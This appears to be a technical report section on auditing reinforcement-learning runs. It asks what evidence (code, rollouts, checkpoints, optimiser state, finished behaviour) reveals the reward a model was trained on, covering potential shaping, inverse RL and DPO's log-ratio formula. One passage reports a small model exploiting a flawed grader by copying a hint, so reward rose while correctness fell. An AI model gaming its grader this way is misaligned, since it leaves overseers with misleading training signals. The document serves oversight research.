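Some learning algorithms keep a table of *Q-values*. Q(s, a) is the algorithm's current estimate of the future reward from taking action a in state s. In *Q-learning*, after the agent takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the program moves Q(s, a) a fraction α of the way towards

r + γ · (the highest Q-value in s′)

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two Q-learning agents. One receives shaping rewards based on a potential function Φ, while the other receives no shaping rewards but starts with each Q-value higher by Φ(s). Wiewiora proves that if both have the same experiences, their Q-values change by the same amounts.

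For example, let γ = 0.9, α = 0.5, r = 1, Φ(s) = 2 and Φ(s′) = 3. The shaped learner starts with all its Q-values at 0, and its shaping reward is 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7. Its target is 1.7, so its Q-value rises from 0 to 0.85. The unshaped learner starts with Q-values of 2 in state s and 3 in state s′. Its target is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so its Q-value rises from 2 to 2.85. Both Q-values rise by 0.85, and the two Q-tables still differ by Φ in every state, so the same argument applies to the next step.

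Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect the differences between the actions' Q-values. If the learners choose actions using only those differences, they have the same action probabilities as each other. Most common selection rules meet this condition, including always taking the action with the highest Q-value, taking it except for occasional random actions, and choosing with softmax probabilities.

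Two programs with different reward code can therefore learn identically. Programs can also learn very differently despite having the same reward code if their initial values differ. Müller and Kudenko trained agents to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using the true value of each state as the potential. When the Q-values all started at −1, or all at 1, the agents hadn't converged after 100,000 steps. When the Q-values started at 0, the agents converged quickly but took much longer to become stable. Moving the initial values 0.01 away from zero fixed this delay.

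Wiewiora's proof covers tabular Q-learning and extends to Sarsa and other temporal-difference methods. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that the result holds for neural networks, arbitrary learning rules, or policies that depend on the absolute size of the Q-values. Müller and Kudenko add that changing the potential during training isn't equivalent to any change of initial values, even when the best policy stays the same.

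GRPO has no Q-values, so the equivalence doesn't apply to it directly. Other methods for language models train a separate network to predict reward. An auditor comparing two such runs would need that network's initial weights as well as the reward code and the starting model.

### What each kind of evidence leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) provides a general way to decide whether evidence about a reward is enough to answer a given question. All possible reward functions can be partitioned into groups that would produce exactly the same evidence, and separately into groups that give the same answer to the question. The evidence is sufficient if each of its groups fits entirely inside one of the question's groups. In symbols, if f(R) is the evidence that reward R produces and g(R)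 is the answer, then f(R₁) = f(R₂) must imply g(R₁) = g(R₂).

GRPO, for example, computes the same advantages whether a grader gives 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, or 5 and 3. No analysis of the advantages can therefore show whether wrong answers earned any reward.

Skalse and colleagues work out these groups for many kinds of evidence, assuming unlimited data. In the table, an *entropy-regularised* policy maximises reward plus a bonus, of known weight, for keeping its actions varied. *Redistribution* moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average.

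| Evidence | Changes to the reward that it can't detect |
|---|---|
| The optimal actions in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| An entropy-regularised policy | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Exact returns of full episodes | Potential shaping with zero potential at the start |
| Noisy comparisons of full episodes | Potential shaping with the same potential at every start |
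| Error-free comparisons of full episodes | The same, plus positive rescaling and possibly more |
| Noisy comparisons of any parts of episodes | None |

The table leaves out rewards for events that can't happen. The rows about full episodes also leave out events that can't be reached from a starting state.

Optimal actions reveal very little about the reward, because they show which action is best but not by how much. An entropy-regularised policy gives better actions higher probabilities, so it also shows how much better they are. Inferring a reward from a real model's behaviour requires assumptions about how the model chooses its actions.

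It may seem odd that noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones. Skalse and colleagues assume a particular kind of noise, in which a judge prefers episode 2 to episode 1 with probability

exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns and β sets how reliable the judge is. With β = 1, a judge who prefers an episode 73% of the time reveals a difference of 1, and one who prefers it 88% of the time reveals a difference of 2. An error-free judge would choose the better episode every time in both cases. The advantage depends heavily on knowing the form of the noise. If real judges make mistakes in some other pattern, the inferred sizes will be wrong.

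When outcomes are random, the best choice depends on how far apart the rewards are as well as their order. Suppose an agent can take a guaranteed reward of 2 or toss a coin for 0 or 3. The guaranteed reward is better, because the coin toss is worth 1.5 on average. If the 3 were a 5, the coin toss would be worth 2.5 and would be the better choice, but the ranking of the three outcomes would be the same. An auditor with only error-free rankings of the outcomes couldn't tell which choice has the higher average reward.

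Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two kinds of evidence narrows down the possible reward functions if each reveals changes to the reward that the other misses. For example, Q-values reveal potential shaping but not redistribution, while exact returns reveal redistribution but not some kinds of potential shaping. In a fixed environment, most kinds of evidence miss similar changes, so collecting several kinds may help less than an auditor hopes.

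### When the environment changes

Redistributing reward among an action's possible outcomes is harmless as long as the average reward and the environment stay the same. Suppose an action in training leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 in either case, and another gives −54 for X and 56 for Y, which also averages 1. The two have the same Q-values, so they have the same optimal and entropy-regularised policies.

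Now suppose that after deployment the action leads to X with probability 0.6. The first reward still averages 1, but the second averages 0.6 × (−54) + 0.4 × 56 = −10. More generally, Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 4.2 shows that for any reward and any change in the transition probabilities, we can find a second reward that looks the same in training but has whatever average we choose for every action whose probabilities changed.

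The proof is short. If x and y are the rewards for X and Y, the second reward must satisfy two equations:

- 0.5x + 0.5y = 1
- 0.6x + 0.4y = L

where L is the average we want after deployment. The two lists of probabilities differ and each adds up to 1, so neither is a multiple of the other, and the equations have a solution for every L. The same is true with more than two possible results.

The theorem allows rewards of any size, so many real cases would be less alarming than it suggests. If the auditor knows that the grader's scores lie between 0 and 2, the average after deployment must lie between 0.8 and 1.2 in this example. The problem disappears if the reward depends only on the state and action, because there is nothing to redistribute. Stored rollouts with their rewards can also help, because they would show the −54 and the 56 separately.

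An auditor can also rule out more candidate rewards by observing policies trained on the same reward in several environments, because a candidate has to fit all of those policies. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work that reduces ambiguity in this way.

### Text generation

When a language model answers a prompt, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text, so transitions are deterministic and reward can't be redistributed between alternative results. Transitions may not be deterministic if the model uses tools. A search engine may return different results on different days, so Theorem 4.2 could apply to a model trained to search the web.

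Language-model runs often don't discount rewards (γ = 1). If finished answers also have a potential of zero, the shaping rewards for a whole answer add up to −Φ(x), where x is the prompt. This total is the same for every answer to that prompt, however the potential varies along the way, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average reward.

Suppose the prompt has a potential of 0.5, and the program gives a shaping reward halfway through each answer and another at the end. Three answers have different potentials at the halfway point:

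| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's score | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Halfway potential | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Shaping reward, first half | +0.4 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| Shaping reward, second half | −0.9 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Total reward | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Advantage without shaping | +1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| Advantage with shaping | +1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |

The shaping rewards total −0.5 for each answer, so they have no effect on the update, even though they appear to favour A and C early on.

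Ignoring the terminal condition would change the result, because a potential that varies between finished answers adds a second score to the reward. If the program gave the finished answers potentials of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, the total rewards would be 0.7, 0.9 and −0.1. The advantages would be about +0.46, +0.93 and −1.39, so the run would favour B over A.

The program also has to add up an answer's rewards before it computes the advantages. Some programs instead credit each token with all the rewards that follow it, so shaping changes a token's credit by −Φ(s), where s is the text before the token. This change is the same whichever token the model chooses, so individual updates change but the expected update doesn't. If the program credits each token only with its own immediate reward, shaping can change the expected update too. In the table, the first half of A would gain 0.4 and the first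 half of B would lose 0.3, regardless of the grader's scores.

A mismatch in the discount factor can turn shaping into a length penalty. Suppose a developer copies a shaping function with γ = 0.99 into a program that adds up rewards without discounting, and the potential is 0.5 until the answer is finished. The shaping rewards total about −1.0 for a 100-token answer and −5.5 for a 1,000-token answer. If the grader gives at most 1, length would usually matter more than correctness.

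Conversely, without discounting, any extra rewards that change the totals of all answers to a prompt by the same amount are potential shaping with zero potential at the end. This is because two different texts never become the same text as the model adds tokens, so each state has only one possible history. We can therefore define Φ(s) as Φ(x) plus the extra rewards received so far. Spreading a final score over the tokens fits the same formula here with Φ(x) = 0, although Bahrpeyma classifies it as a separate technique.

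To compare two graders in a GRPO run that uses total rewards, an auditor can run both on the stored answers and subtract one set of totals from the other. If the difference is the same for every answer to a given prompt, the two graders give the same advantages on those answers, even if their code looks different. The difference can vary between prompts, which noisy comparisons don't allow in Skalse and colleagues' table because their judges also compare episodes with different starting points. A judge who only compares answers to the same prompt can't detect that variation either.

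GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, so if the small constant ε is negligible, the scale of the rewards can vary between prompts without changing the update. Suppose a developer gives 1 for a right answer to a maths question and 10 for a safe answer to a dangerous request, intending safety to count ten times as much. The factor of ten cancels out of the reward part of the update. The developer could give safety more weight by including more dangerous requests in the training data.

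## Recovering the reward from checkpoints and gradients

Two rewards that lead to the same finished model can push it in different directions along the way. Suppose a model starts out giving answers A, B and C with equal probability. One grader scores them 1, 0.9 and 0, and another scores them 1, 0 and 0. After enough training under either grader, the model always answers A. But if each answer has its own logit and the program doesn't rescale rewards, the first expected updates are:

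| Scores for A, B and C | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.9, 0 | +0.122 | +0.089 | −0.211 |
| 1, 0, 0 | +0.222 | −0.111 | −0.111 |

Early in training, B becomes more likely under one grader and less likely under the other. An auditor could therefore tell from an early checkpoint, but not from the finished model, that B earned partial credit.

Watching a model learn helps only if the auditor knows something about how it learns. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) first assume only that the learner is *no-regret*, meaning that its average reward approaches that of the best choice. They prove that an observer can then identify the best action but not the full reward. For example, if a learner picks the same action from the start, that action might earn 1 and the others 0, or all of them might earn the same.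 The observer can recover the full reward, up to a constant shift, if the learner chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability and its reward estimates become accurate over time. An auditor of a training run has an advantage over this observer, because the code specifies the update.

### Least squares on parameter changes

Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of *features*, such as an answer's length and whether it is correct. The auditor knows how to measure each feature but not its weight w.

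1. Let ψₖ be the average total of feature k under the current policy. The expected return is then w₁ψ₁ + w₂ψ₂ + …, with any discounting included in the totals.
2. The gradient of the return is the same weighted sum of the features' gradients. If we put those gradients side by side as the columns of a matrix A, the gradient is Aw.
3. A plain gradient step with learning rate α changes the parameters by Δ = αAw.
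4. The auditor chooses the weights that best explain all the observed changes, by minimising Σₜ ‖Δₜ − αₜAₜw‖² over the steps t. The solution is

ŵ = (Σₜ αₜ² AₜᵀAₜ)⁻¹ (Σₜ αₜ AₜᵀΔₜ)

The auditor can estimate A without knowing the reward. To estimate A's column for length in a language model, the auditor samples answers from the checkpoint, multiplies each answer's length by the direction that makes that answer more likely, and averages the results.

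The formula works only if the matrix in the first bracket is invertible. This is the *rank condition*, and it fails if some change to the weights would leave the predicted update the same at every step. Ramponi and colleagues use a slightly stronger condition, that the weighted sum of the matrices Aₜ has full rank. This is sufficient but not necessary, because two steps with opposite feature gradients would cancel in the sum but could still determine the weights.

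Some features always fail the condition. For example, the average of potential shaping with zero potential at the end doesn't depend on the policy, so its gradient is zero and no number of checkpoints can reveal its weight.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has two parameters and the reward has two features, length and correctness. At one step, the gradient of average length is (1, 2) and the gradient of average correctness is (2, 4). After dividing by the learning rate, the auditor finds that the parameters changed by (3, 6). The weights must satisfy

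w₁(1, 2) + w₂(2, 4) = (3, 6)

Both coordinates give the same equation, w₁ + 2w₂ = 3. The grader might have rewarded only length, with weights (3, 0), or only correctness, with weights (0, 1.5). It might also have penalised length, with weights (−1, 2). Length and correctness move this model in the same direction, perhaps because its longer answers are the ones that work through the problem properly, so one step isn't enough to determine both weights.

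At a later step, the two gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the rescaled change is (1, 1). This gives w = (1, 1), which also satisfies the first equation, so the run rewarded both features.

The second step alone determined w₁ and w₂ here, but two steps that are each inconclusive can also determine them together. If both gradients at the later step had been (1, 1) and the change had been (2, 2), the auditor would have learned only that w₁ + w₂ = 2. Combined with w₁ + 2w₂ = 3 from the earlier step, this again gives w₁ = w₂ = 1.

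A real model has so many parameters that two feature gradients will almost never be exactly parallel, but they can be so nearly parallel that a small measurement error greatly changes the recovered weights. Suppose the correctness gradient at the first step is (2, 4.1) instead of (2, 4), so that weights of (1, 1) produce a change of (3, 6.1). If the auditor measures (3, 6.2), an error of less than 2% in one coordinate, solving for the weights gives (−1, 2). The auditor would conclude that the run penalised length when it actually rewarded it.

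### Noisy gradients and missing information

The auditor has to estimate the feature gradients from a limited number of rollouts. Ramponi and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error in the weights, which shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts per policy. The bound grows as the rank condition comes closer to failing and as the number of parameters or features increases. Observing more steps reduces only part of the bound, because errors in the feature gradients also create a bias that doesn't average out.

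For example, suppose there is one feature with a weight of 1, and its true gradient is 1 at every step. The auditor's gradient estimates are each off by 1, so half are 2 and half are 0. Least squares then gives a weight of (2 + 0)/(4 + 0) = 0.5, however many steps the auditor observes. With errors of 0.1 it gives 0.99, but reducing the errors that much takes about a hundred times as many rollouts.

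If the learning rates are also unknown, Ramponi and colleagues alternate between estimating the reward weights and a positive learning rate for each step. Doubling every weight and halving every rate gives the same parameter changes, so the method identifies the weights only up to a positive rescaling.

Unknown rates can leave much more than that undetermined. In the example with two inconclusive steps, the auditor needed to know that w₁ + w₂ was 2 and w₁ + 2w₂ was 3. If each step has its own unknown rate, the auditor learns only that both sums are positive, which leaves a wide range of possible weights. The rank condition is therefore sufficient only when the learning rates are known, though training programs usually log them.

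Ramponi and colleagues also cover observers who see only behaviour. The observer fits a policy to the actions from each stage of learning, then treats the fitted parameters as checkpoints. An auditor who has the real checkpoints can skip the fitting.

### Tests in small environments

Ramponi and colleagues first tested the method on a grid with five kinds of region, worth −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. With enough rollouts, they recovered the weights from a single learning step. With only five 20-move rollouts per learning step, they needed several steps. The lasting bias didn't seem to matter in practice, but they normalised the weights before comparing them, which would hide any bias that shrank all the weights by the same factor.

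The method also recovered the weights when the learner used Q-learning or one of two other algorithms that don't take plain gradient steps. This is encouraging, but a grid with five features is an easy test.

In a preliminary driving experiment, a simulated car learned to join a higher-priority road at a junction. After observing ten updates, Ramponi and colleagues obtained these normalised weights:

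| Feature | True weight | Recovered weight |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 0.0017 | 0.0401 |
| Jerkiness | 0.0003 | 0.0174 |
| Harsh slowing | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Crashing | 0.9980 | 0.9424 |

The paper describes the recovered weights as quite similar to the real ones. They are in the right order, so an auditor could correctly tell what mattered most. But relative to crashing, the estimate for time is about 25 times too large and the estimate for jerkiness about 60 times too large, which would badly mislead an auditor about how the run traded safety against speed.

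The hardest tests used the physics simulator MuJoCo, with a one-legged hopping robot (Hopper) and a robot arm that reaches for a target (Reacher). The learners used PPO, a clipped policy-gradient method. Ramponi and colleagues observed updates 10 to 20, because earlier ones were too noisy, then trained a new agent on the recovered reward. Over ten runs, the recovered reward worked well for Hopper. It also worked for Reacher, but learning was slower.

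These results show that the recovered reward is useful for training, but they don't show that it is correct, because very different rewards can have the same best policy.

### Other assumptions about the update

Ramponi and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one from Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, which introduced the problem. Jacq and colleagues assume *soft policy improvement*. At each step the learner works out the long-run value Q of every action under its current policy, including a bonus for varied behaviour, and switches to a new policy π₂ with

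π₂(a | s) proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α)

Here α is the weight of the bonus, not a learning rate. Taking logarithms gives Q(s, a) = α log π₂(a | s) plus a term that depends only on the state. This term amounts to potential shaping, so an observer who knows α, the discount factor and how the environment responds to actions can identify the reward up to shaping from two successive policies, without needing a list of features.

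When the learner follows this rule exactly, the method works perfectly. On a small grid, one improvement raised a learner's score from −19.7 to 0.72, and an agent trained on the reward recovered from that step scored 5.68, the highest possible. For PPO learners in MuJoCo, Jacq and colleagues scaled scores so that the first policy they observed scored 0 and the last scored 1. Agents trained on the recovered rewards scored 1.54 on Reacher, 1.40 on HalfCheetah and 1.53 on Ant, but −0.99 on Hopper. Jacq and colleagues suggest that the hopping robot fell over so often early in training that the observer inferred that lying on the ground was rewarding.

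Ramponi and colleagues did better on Hopper than Jacq and colleagues, but the two results aren't directly comparable. Ramponi and colleagues supplied two sensible features, the distance moved and the size of the action, while Jacq and colleagues' method had to learn a neural-network reward from scratch.

Soft policy improvement describes fine-tuning poorly. If we treat a whole answer as one action, it implies that the first update makes the policy depend only on the reward and not on the starting model. Real updates are small, so an auditor who assumed soft policy improvement would conclude that the run rewarded whatever the starting model already tended to write.

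Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, again use gradient steps but represent the reward with a neural network. They assume the learner has a known, small learning rate and uses a version of REINFORCE that credits each action with only the next reward. The small learning rate keeps neighbouring policies similar, so they fit one policy to each group of 15 consecutive rollouts. Larger groups provide more data but mix policies that differ more.

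In a test on a 7-by-7 grid with 5,000 rollouts, agents trained on the recovered reward averaged 57.8, against 57.5 for agents trained on the true reward. The first 750 rollouts were enough to show the reward's general shape. However, the average fell to 46.9 when the observer's policy network had 32 hidden units instead of the learner's 16. Estimates were less certain for squares the learner rarely visited.

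| Source | Assumption about the learner | Form of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Jacq and colleagues | Soft policy improvement | Any function of state and action |
| Ramponi and colleagues | Plain gradient steps on expected return | Weighted sum of known features |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | REINFORCE steps with a known, small learning rate | Neural network |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, weaker assumption | Average reward approaches the best possible | Only the best action is recoverable |

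### What goes wrong with language models

No published work seems to have recovered a reinforcement-learning reward from a language model's checkpoints at any scale. The least-squares method would face at least four problems.

*Missing features.* If the grader rewarded a feature that isn't on the auditor's list, least squares attributes its effect to the features that are listed. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a half-billion-parameter model trained to replace digits in a sequence. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. Under GRPO, reward rose while correctness fell, because the model learned to copy the hint. If an auditor's only feature was whether the whole answer was correct, the estimated weight would be negative at any step that lowered correctness. The auditor would conclude that the run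 penalised correct answers, even though the grader gave them full marks. When much of the parameter change is left unexplained, a feature may be missing, but noise can have the same effect.

At Hugging Face's default interval, checkpoints are 500 updates apart, so each observed change is the sum of 500 updates, and the feature gradients may have changed direction considerably in between. This would matter less if the parameters moved in a straight line, and Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) find in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* that they nearly do. Keeping only the largest component of the change in each weight matrix preserved about 99% of the improvement in reasoning, and that component moved almost linearly. If that is right, little information is lost between widely spaced checkpoints, and having more of them may not help much.

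In *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) dispute the linearity. They fitted straight lines to the same kind of component over ten checkpoints and used the lines to predict the next five. For more than half of the parameter updates, the prediction was worse than guessing the average. Cai and colleagues mainly measured linearity by how well the component's direction fits the model's accuracy at the same checkpoints, which is an easier test than predicting later parameters. An auditor shouldn't assume that the path between two checkpoints was straight.

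*Noise and weak signals.* Each update uses a small sample of questions and answers, so it differs from the expected update. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) notes that prompts the starting model already handles well cause only weak updates. Under GRPO, a question that the model always gets right causes no update, so the checkpoints contain no evidence of how the grader scored it.

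With Adam, the parameter change generally doesn't point along the gradient. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the expected update is no longer a fixed matrix times the weights. An auditor could instead score the rollouts with several candidate graders, compute the update each would have produced, and see which is closest to the actual update.

Recovery has worked better for supervised fine-tuning. TRACE, the method that detects training towards harmful compliance, also uses least squares. It fits a model's total parameter change as a non-negative mixture of two reference changes, one from harmful and one from harmless fine-tuning. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* reports rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992 between the harmful share of this fit and the proportion of harmful examples in the training data, across four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.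 The harmful share fell when the target answers changed from compliance to refusal but the prompts stayed the same, so it reflects the answers used in training and not just the prompts.

*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) uses the starting model's gradients and the finished model to pick out text similar to the fine-tuning data. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the data came from each of several known categories. With BERT, a small language model, its average error per category was 0.074 using the real checkpoints and 0.047 using points on a straight line between the starting and finished models. The straight line contains no information beyond its two ends, so the higher error with real checkpoints shows that the method used them poorly, not that they are uninformative.

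### Which records remove which ambiguity

An auditor who also has the optimiser's state can get around Adam's rescaling. Adam's running average m follows the rule

m_new = β₁ · m_old + (1 − β₁) · g

where g is the gradient that the program passed to the optimiser. With states from before and after a step, the auditor can solve for g. If β₁ is 0.9 and m rises from 0.20 to 0.21 for some parameter, then g = (0.21 − 0.18)/0.1 = 0.3. Even one saved state is useful, because m is an average of recent gradients, with about 65% of the weight on the last ten steps. The auditor can compare it with feature gradients computed at the same checkpoint, which largely avoids the problem of 500-step gaps.

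With the seeds, data order, checkpoint and original software, the auditor may be able to regenerate the exact answers used in an update. The gradient from the reward is a sum of known directions, one for each answer, multiplied by unknown advantages. The auditor can therefore use least squares to solve for the advantages without a list of features. A batch of 64 questions with eight answers each has 512 unknowns, while a small language model provides hundreds of millions of equations. In principle this would show which answers the run favoured even if the developers withheld the grader and the rewards. It would require very precise records, and it would recover only the advantages, so the auditor still could not tell the 1/0 grader from the 5/3 grader.

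The table assumes that the auditor has the training code and that the records are genuine.

| Record | Ambiguity it removes | What remains ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar curves | Whether average reward rose, and whether a reward component had stopped varying | Which answers earned the reward |
| Rewards for each rollout, with the text | Which sampled answers scored higher, by how much, and whether wrong answers earned anything | Which of several correlated features the grader responded to, and how it would score other answers |
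| Seeds and data order | Which questions and random draws went into each update | How the grader scored the answers |
| Checkpoints | Which way the parameters moved, and how likely each answer was at that point | Features with parallel gradients, and the path between checkpoints |
| Optimiser state | How much of a parameter change came from the current gradient, and how much from Adam's memory and rescaling | Rewards that produce the same gradient |

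## Recovering the reward from the finished model's behaviour

Some auditors can only observe what the finished model writes. They can try to infer a reward function from this behaviour using *inverse reinforcement learning*, which assumes that the model is optimising that reward. In one favourable case, a short formula is enough, provided the auditor also has the reference model.

### The log-ratio formula

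Suppose a run maximised the average reward minus β times the reverse KL, and continued until no change to the policy could improve the result. As noted earlier, r − β log(π/π_ref) is then the same for every answer to a given prompt. Otherwise, moving a little probability from one answer to another would improve the result. Rearranging gives the formula in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025):

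r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and Z(x) is the average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's answers. An auditor can't calculate Z(x) without knowing the reward. But Z(x) is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels when the auditor subtracts one answer's reward from another's.

The earlier model answers A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, while the reference model gives each 0.5. The log-ratios are 0.470 for A and −0.916 for B, a difference of 1.386. A's reward was therefore 0.139 higher than B's if β was 0.1, but only 0.069 higher if β was 0.05. The auditor can tell which answer had the higher reward, but needs β from the configuration file to calculate how much higher it was.

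The relative sizes of reward gaps don't depend on β. If the log-ratios of two answers to another prompt differ by 0.693, the reward gap between them was half as large.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses the formula in the other direction, to train a model on pairs of answers in which a rater preferred one. In a model of the rater's choices, it replaces the reward with β times the log-ratio. Z(x) cancels, so the program can train the policy without a separate reward model. After such a run, β times the log-ratio is the reward the program fitted, even if training stopped early. That reward may still be a poor fit to what the raters wanted.

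### When the formula gives wrong answers

In reinforcement learning, the formula holds only at the optimum, and most runs stop before that. If A earned a reward of 1, B earned 0 and β was 0.1, the fully trained model would give B a probability of about 0.005%. If the developers stopped training while B's probability was still 20%, the formula would give a reward gap of 0.139 instead of 1.

Stopping early can also distort comparisons between answers. Suppose the starting model gives A a probability of 1% and B and C 49.5% each, and the grader gives A and B a score of 1 and C a score of 0. If each answer has its own logit, a plain gradient step changes a logit in proportion to the answer's probability, so A's logit barely moves. After one small step, A's log-ratio exceeds C's by only about half as much as B's does. The formula would imply that A's reward was about half of B's, although the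 two were equal.

Many runs have no KL penalty. In those runs, the log-ratio between a right and a wrong answer can keep growing as long as training continues, so its size partly reflects the length of the run.

The recovered reward also depends on the form of the penalty. With k3 in the loss, as in GRPO's published formula, r + β(π_ref/π) must be equal across answers. For the model above and β = 0.1, this gives a reward gap of 0.188 instead of 0.139. GRPO's standardisation would also put these gaps in units that vary between prompts.

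Without the reference model, the auditor can't even tell which answer earned more. The finished model in this table is always (0.8, 0.2), with β = 0.1:

| Reference model's probabilities for A and B | Reward for A minus reward for B |
|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | +0.139 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | −0.081 |

In the last row the model still prefers A, even though training pushed it towards B. If an auditor replaces the missing reference with a publicly available base model, and the developers did supervised fine-tuning before the run, the reward calculated from the formula will include the effects of that fine-tuning.

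### Rewards that explain any behaviour

Outside this favourable case, the auditor faces a problem that Ng and Russell described in 2000. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's main theorem, which says that a policy is optimal if and only if, in every state, following it is worth at least as much as taking any other action once and then returning to it. Each of these conditions is a linear inequality in the rewards. A constant reward, such as zero everywhere, satisfies them all for any policy, because the agent earns the same whatever it does. Observing the agent for longer, or in other environments, therefore can't rule out a constant reward.

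Amin and Singh distinguish this from ambiguity that more observations can remove, as when two rewards have the same best policy in one environment but different best policies in another. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) shows that an observer who can choose the tasks can find the reward quickly. In the proof, the agent can either stay in a state with an unknown reward or move to one with zero reward, and the observer can add a known bonus or penalty for staying.

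Suppose the unknown reward is 0.3, and the observer knows only that it lies between −1 and 1.

- With no bonus or penalty the agent stays, so the reward is at least 0.
- With a penalty of 0.5 it leaves, so the reward is at most 0.5.
- With a penalty of 0.25 it stays, so the reward is between 0.25 and 0.5.

Each demonstration halves the range, so ten reduce its width from 2 to about 0.002. This is not guaranteed if someone else chooses the tasks, because they might keep choosing the same one.

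*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents that receive a bonus of known weight for varied behaviour in addition to their reward. It proves that someone who observes one policy can assign any long-run value to each state and still find a reward that fits. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers, but the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state must sum to 1. The remaining n numbers are the potential-shaping ambiguity again, and they appear in the log-ratio formula as one unknown constant for each prompt.

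Cao and colleagues also prove that behaviour under two discount rates, or in two sufficiently different environments, identifies the reward up to a constant. The condition is that the two settings affect the values of states differently enough. To see why a second discount rate helps, suppose an agent chooses between two actions, each of which pays something now and something one step later. If the bonus has weight 1, the log-odds of choosing the first action are

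(difference in pay now) + γ × (difference in pay later)

If an agent with γ = 0.9 chooses the first action 87% of the time, the log-odds of that choice are 1.9. The first action might give 1.9 more reward now and nothing extra later, or it might give 1 more now and 1 more at the next step. If an agent with the same reward function and γ = 0.5 chooses the first action 82% of the time, the log-odds are 1.5, which fits only the second explanation.

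These remedies are hard to apply to a finished language model because they assume that the agent works out a new best policy whenever the environment changes. A model with fixed parameters doesn't do this when an auditor changes the prompt, and its answer to an unfamiliar prompt depends on how its training generalised. The closest equivalent would be training another copy with the same grader in a different environment, which the developers could do but an outside auditor usually can't arrange.

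### When the decision procedure is unknown

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that assumption. The model that answers A 80% of the time has at least three explanations:

- A is worth more, and the model favours better answers.
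- B is worth more, and the model favours worse answers.
- A and B are worth the same, and the model simply has a habit of answering A.

More observations don't help, because each explanation can fit whatever the model does next. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work either. If simplicity means the length of the shortest program that describes the explanation, some badly wrong explanations are almost as simple as the simplest one. For example, reversing both the reward and the decision procedure adds only two minus signs. An observer therefore needs some assumption about the agent that doesn't come from its behaviour.

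If the question is what the run rewarded, the training code supplies much of the missing information. It shows whether the program made high-scoring answers more or less likely, and therefore which of the first two explanations is right. Someone who saw only the model from Ziegler and colleagues' flipped-sign run would probably conclude that the raters had liked sexually explicit text. The code also contains β, the form of the penalty and the number of steps, which the auditor needs to judge whether the log-ratio formula applies.

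The code specifies how scores changed the parameters during training, but it doesn't show how the finished model chooses its answers, because the effect of those changes on new prompts depends on how the network generalises. The code therefore helps a great deal in recovering the effective objective from behaviour, but much less in identifying the learned goal.

### Two attempts on language models

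Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, made an early attempt with two Pythia models of 70 million and 410 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. They knew the true reward, because they had trained the models themselves to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the grader. They then tried to recover the reward in three steps:

1. They paired non-toxic text from the fine-tuned model with toxic text from the model before fine-tuning.
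2. They converted each text into the list of numbers that a language model uses to represent it internally.
3. They fitted a weighted sum of those numbers that scored the non-toxic text higher, with a double penalty for getting a pair the wrong way round.

The recovered rewards correctly separated toxic from non-toxic sentences 84.15% of the time for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger. Joselowitz and colleagues also used the recovered rewards to train new models. The smaller model's probability of producing toxic text fell from 12.4% to 6.2% with the recovered reward and to 6.7% with the original. The larger model's fell from 23.7% to 22.3% with the recovered reward and to 22.2% with the original, so even the original reward made little difference there.

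This is limited evidence that the method recovered the original reward. The pairs already separated toxic from non-toxic text, so the method depended on knowing which property to look for. The accuracy figures also measure agreement with toxicity labels, not with the original grader. The recovered rewards were slightly more accurate than the grader, whereas an exact copy would have reproduced its mistakes. The method therefore seems to have produced a good toxicity detector, but not necessarily the reward that the run used.

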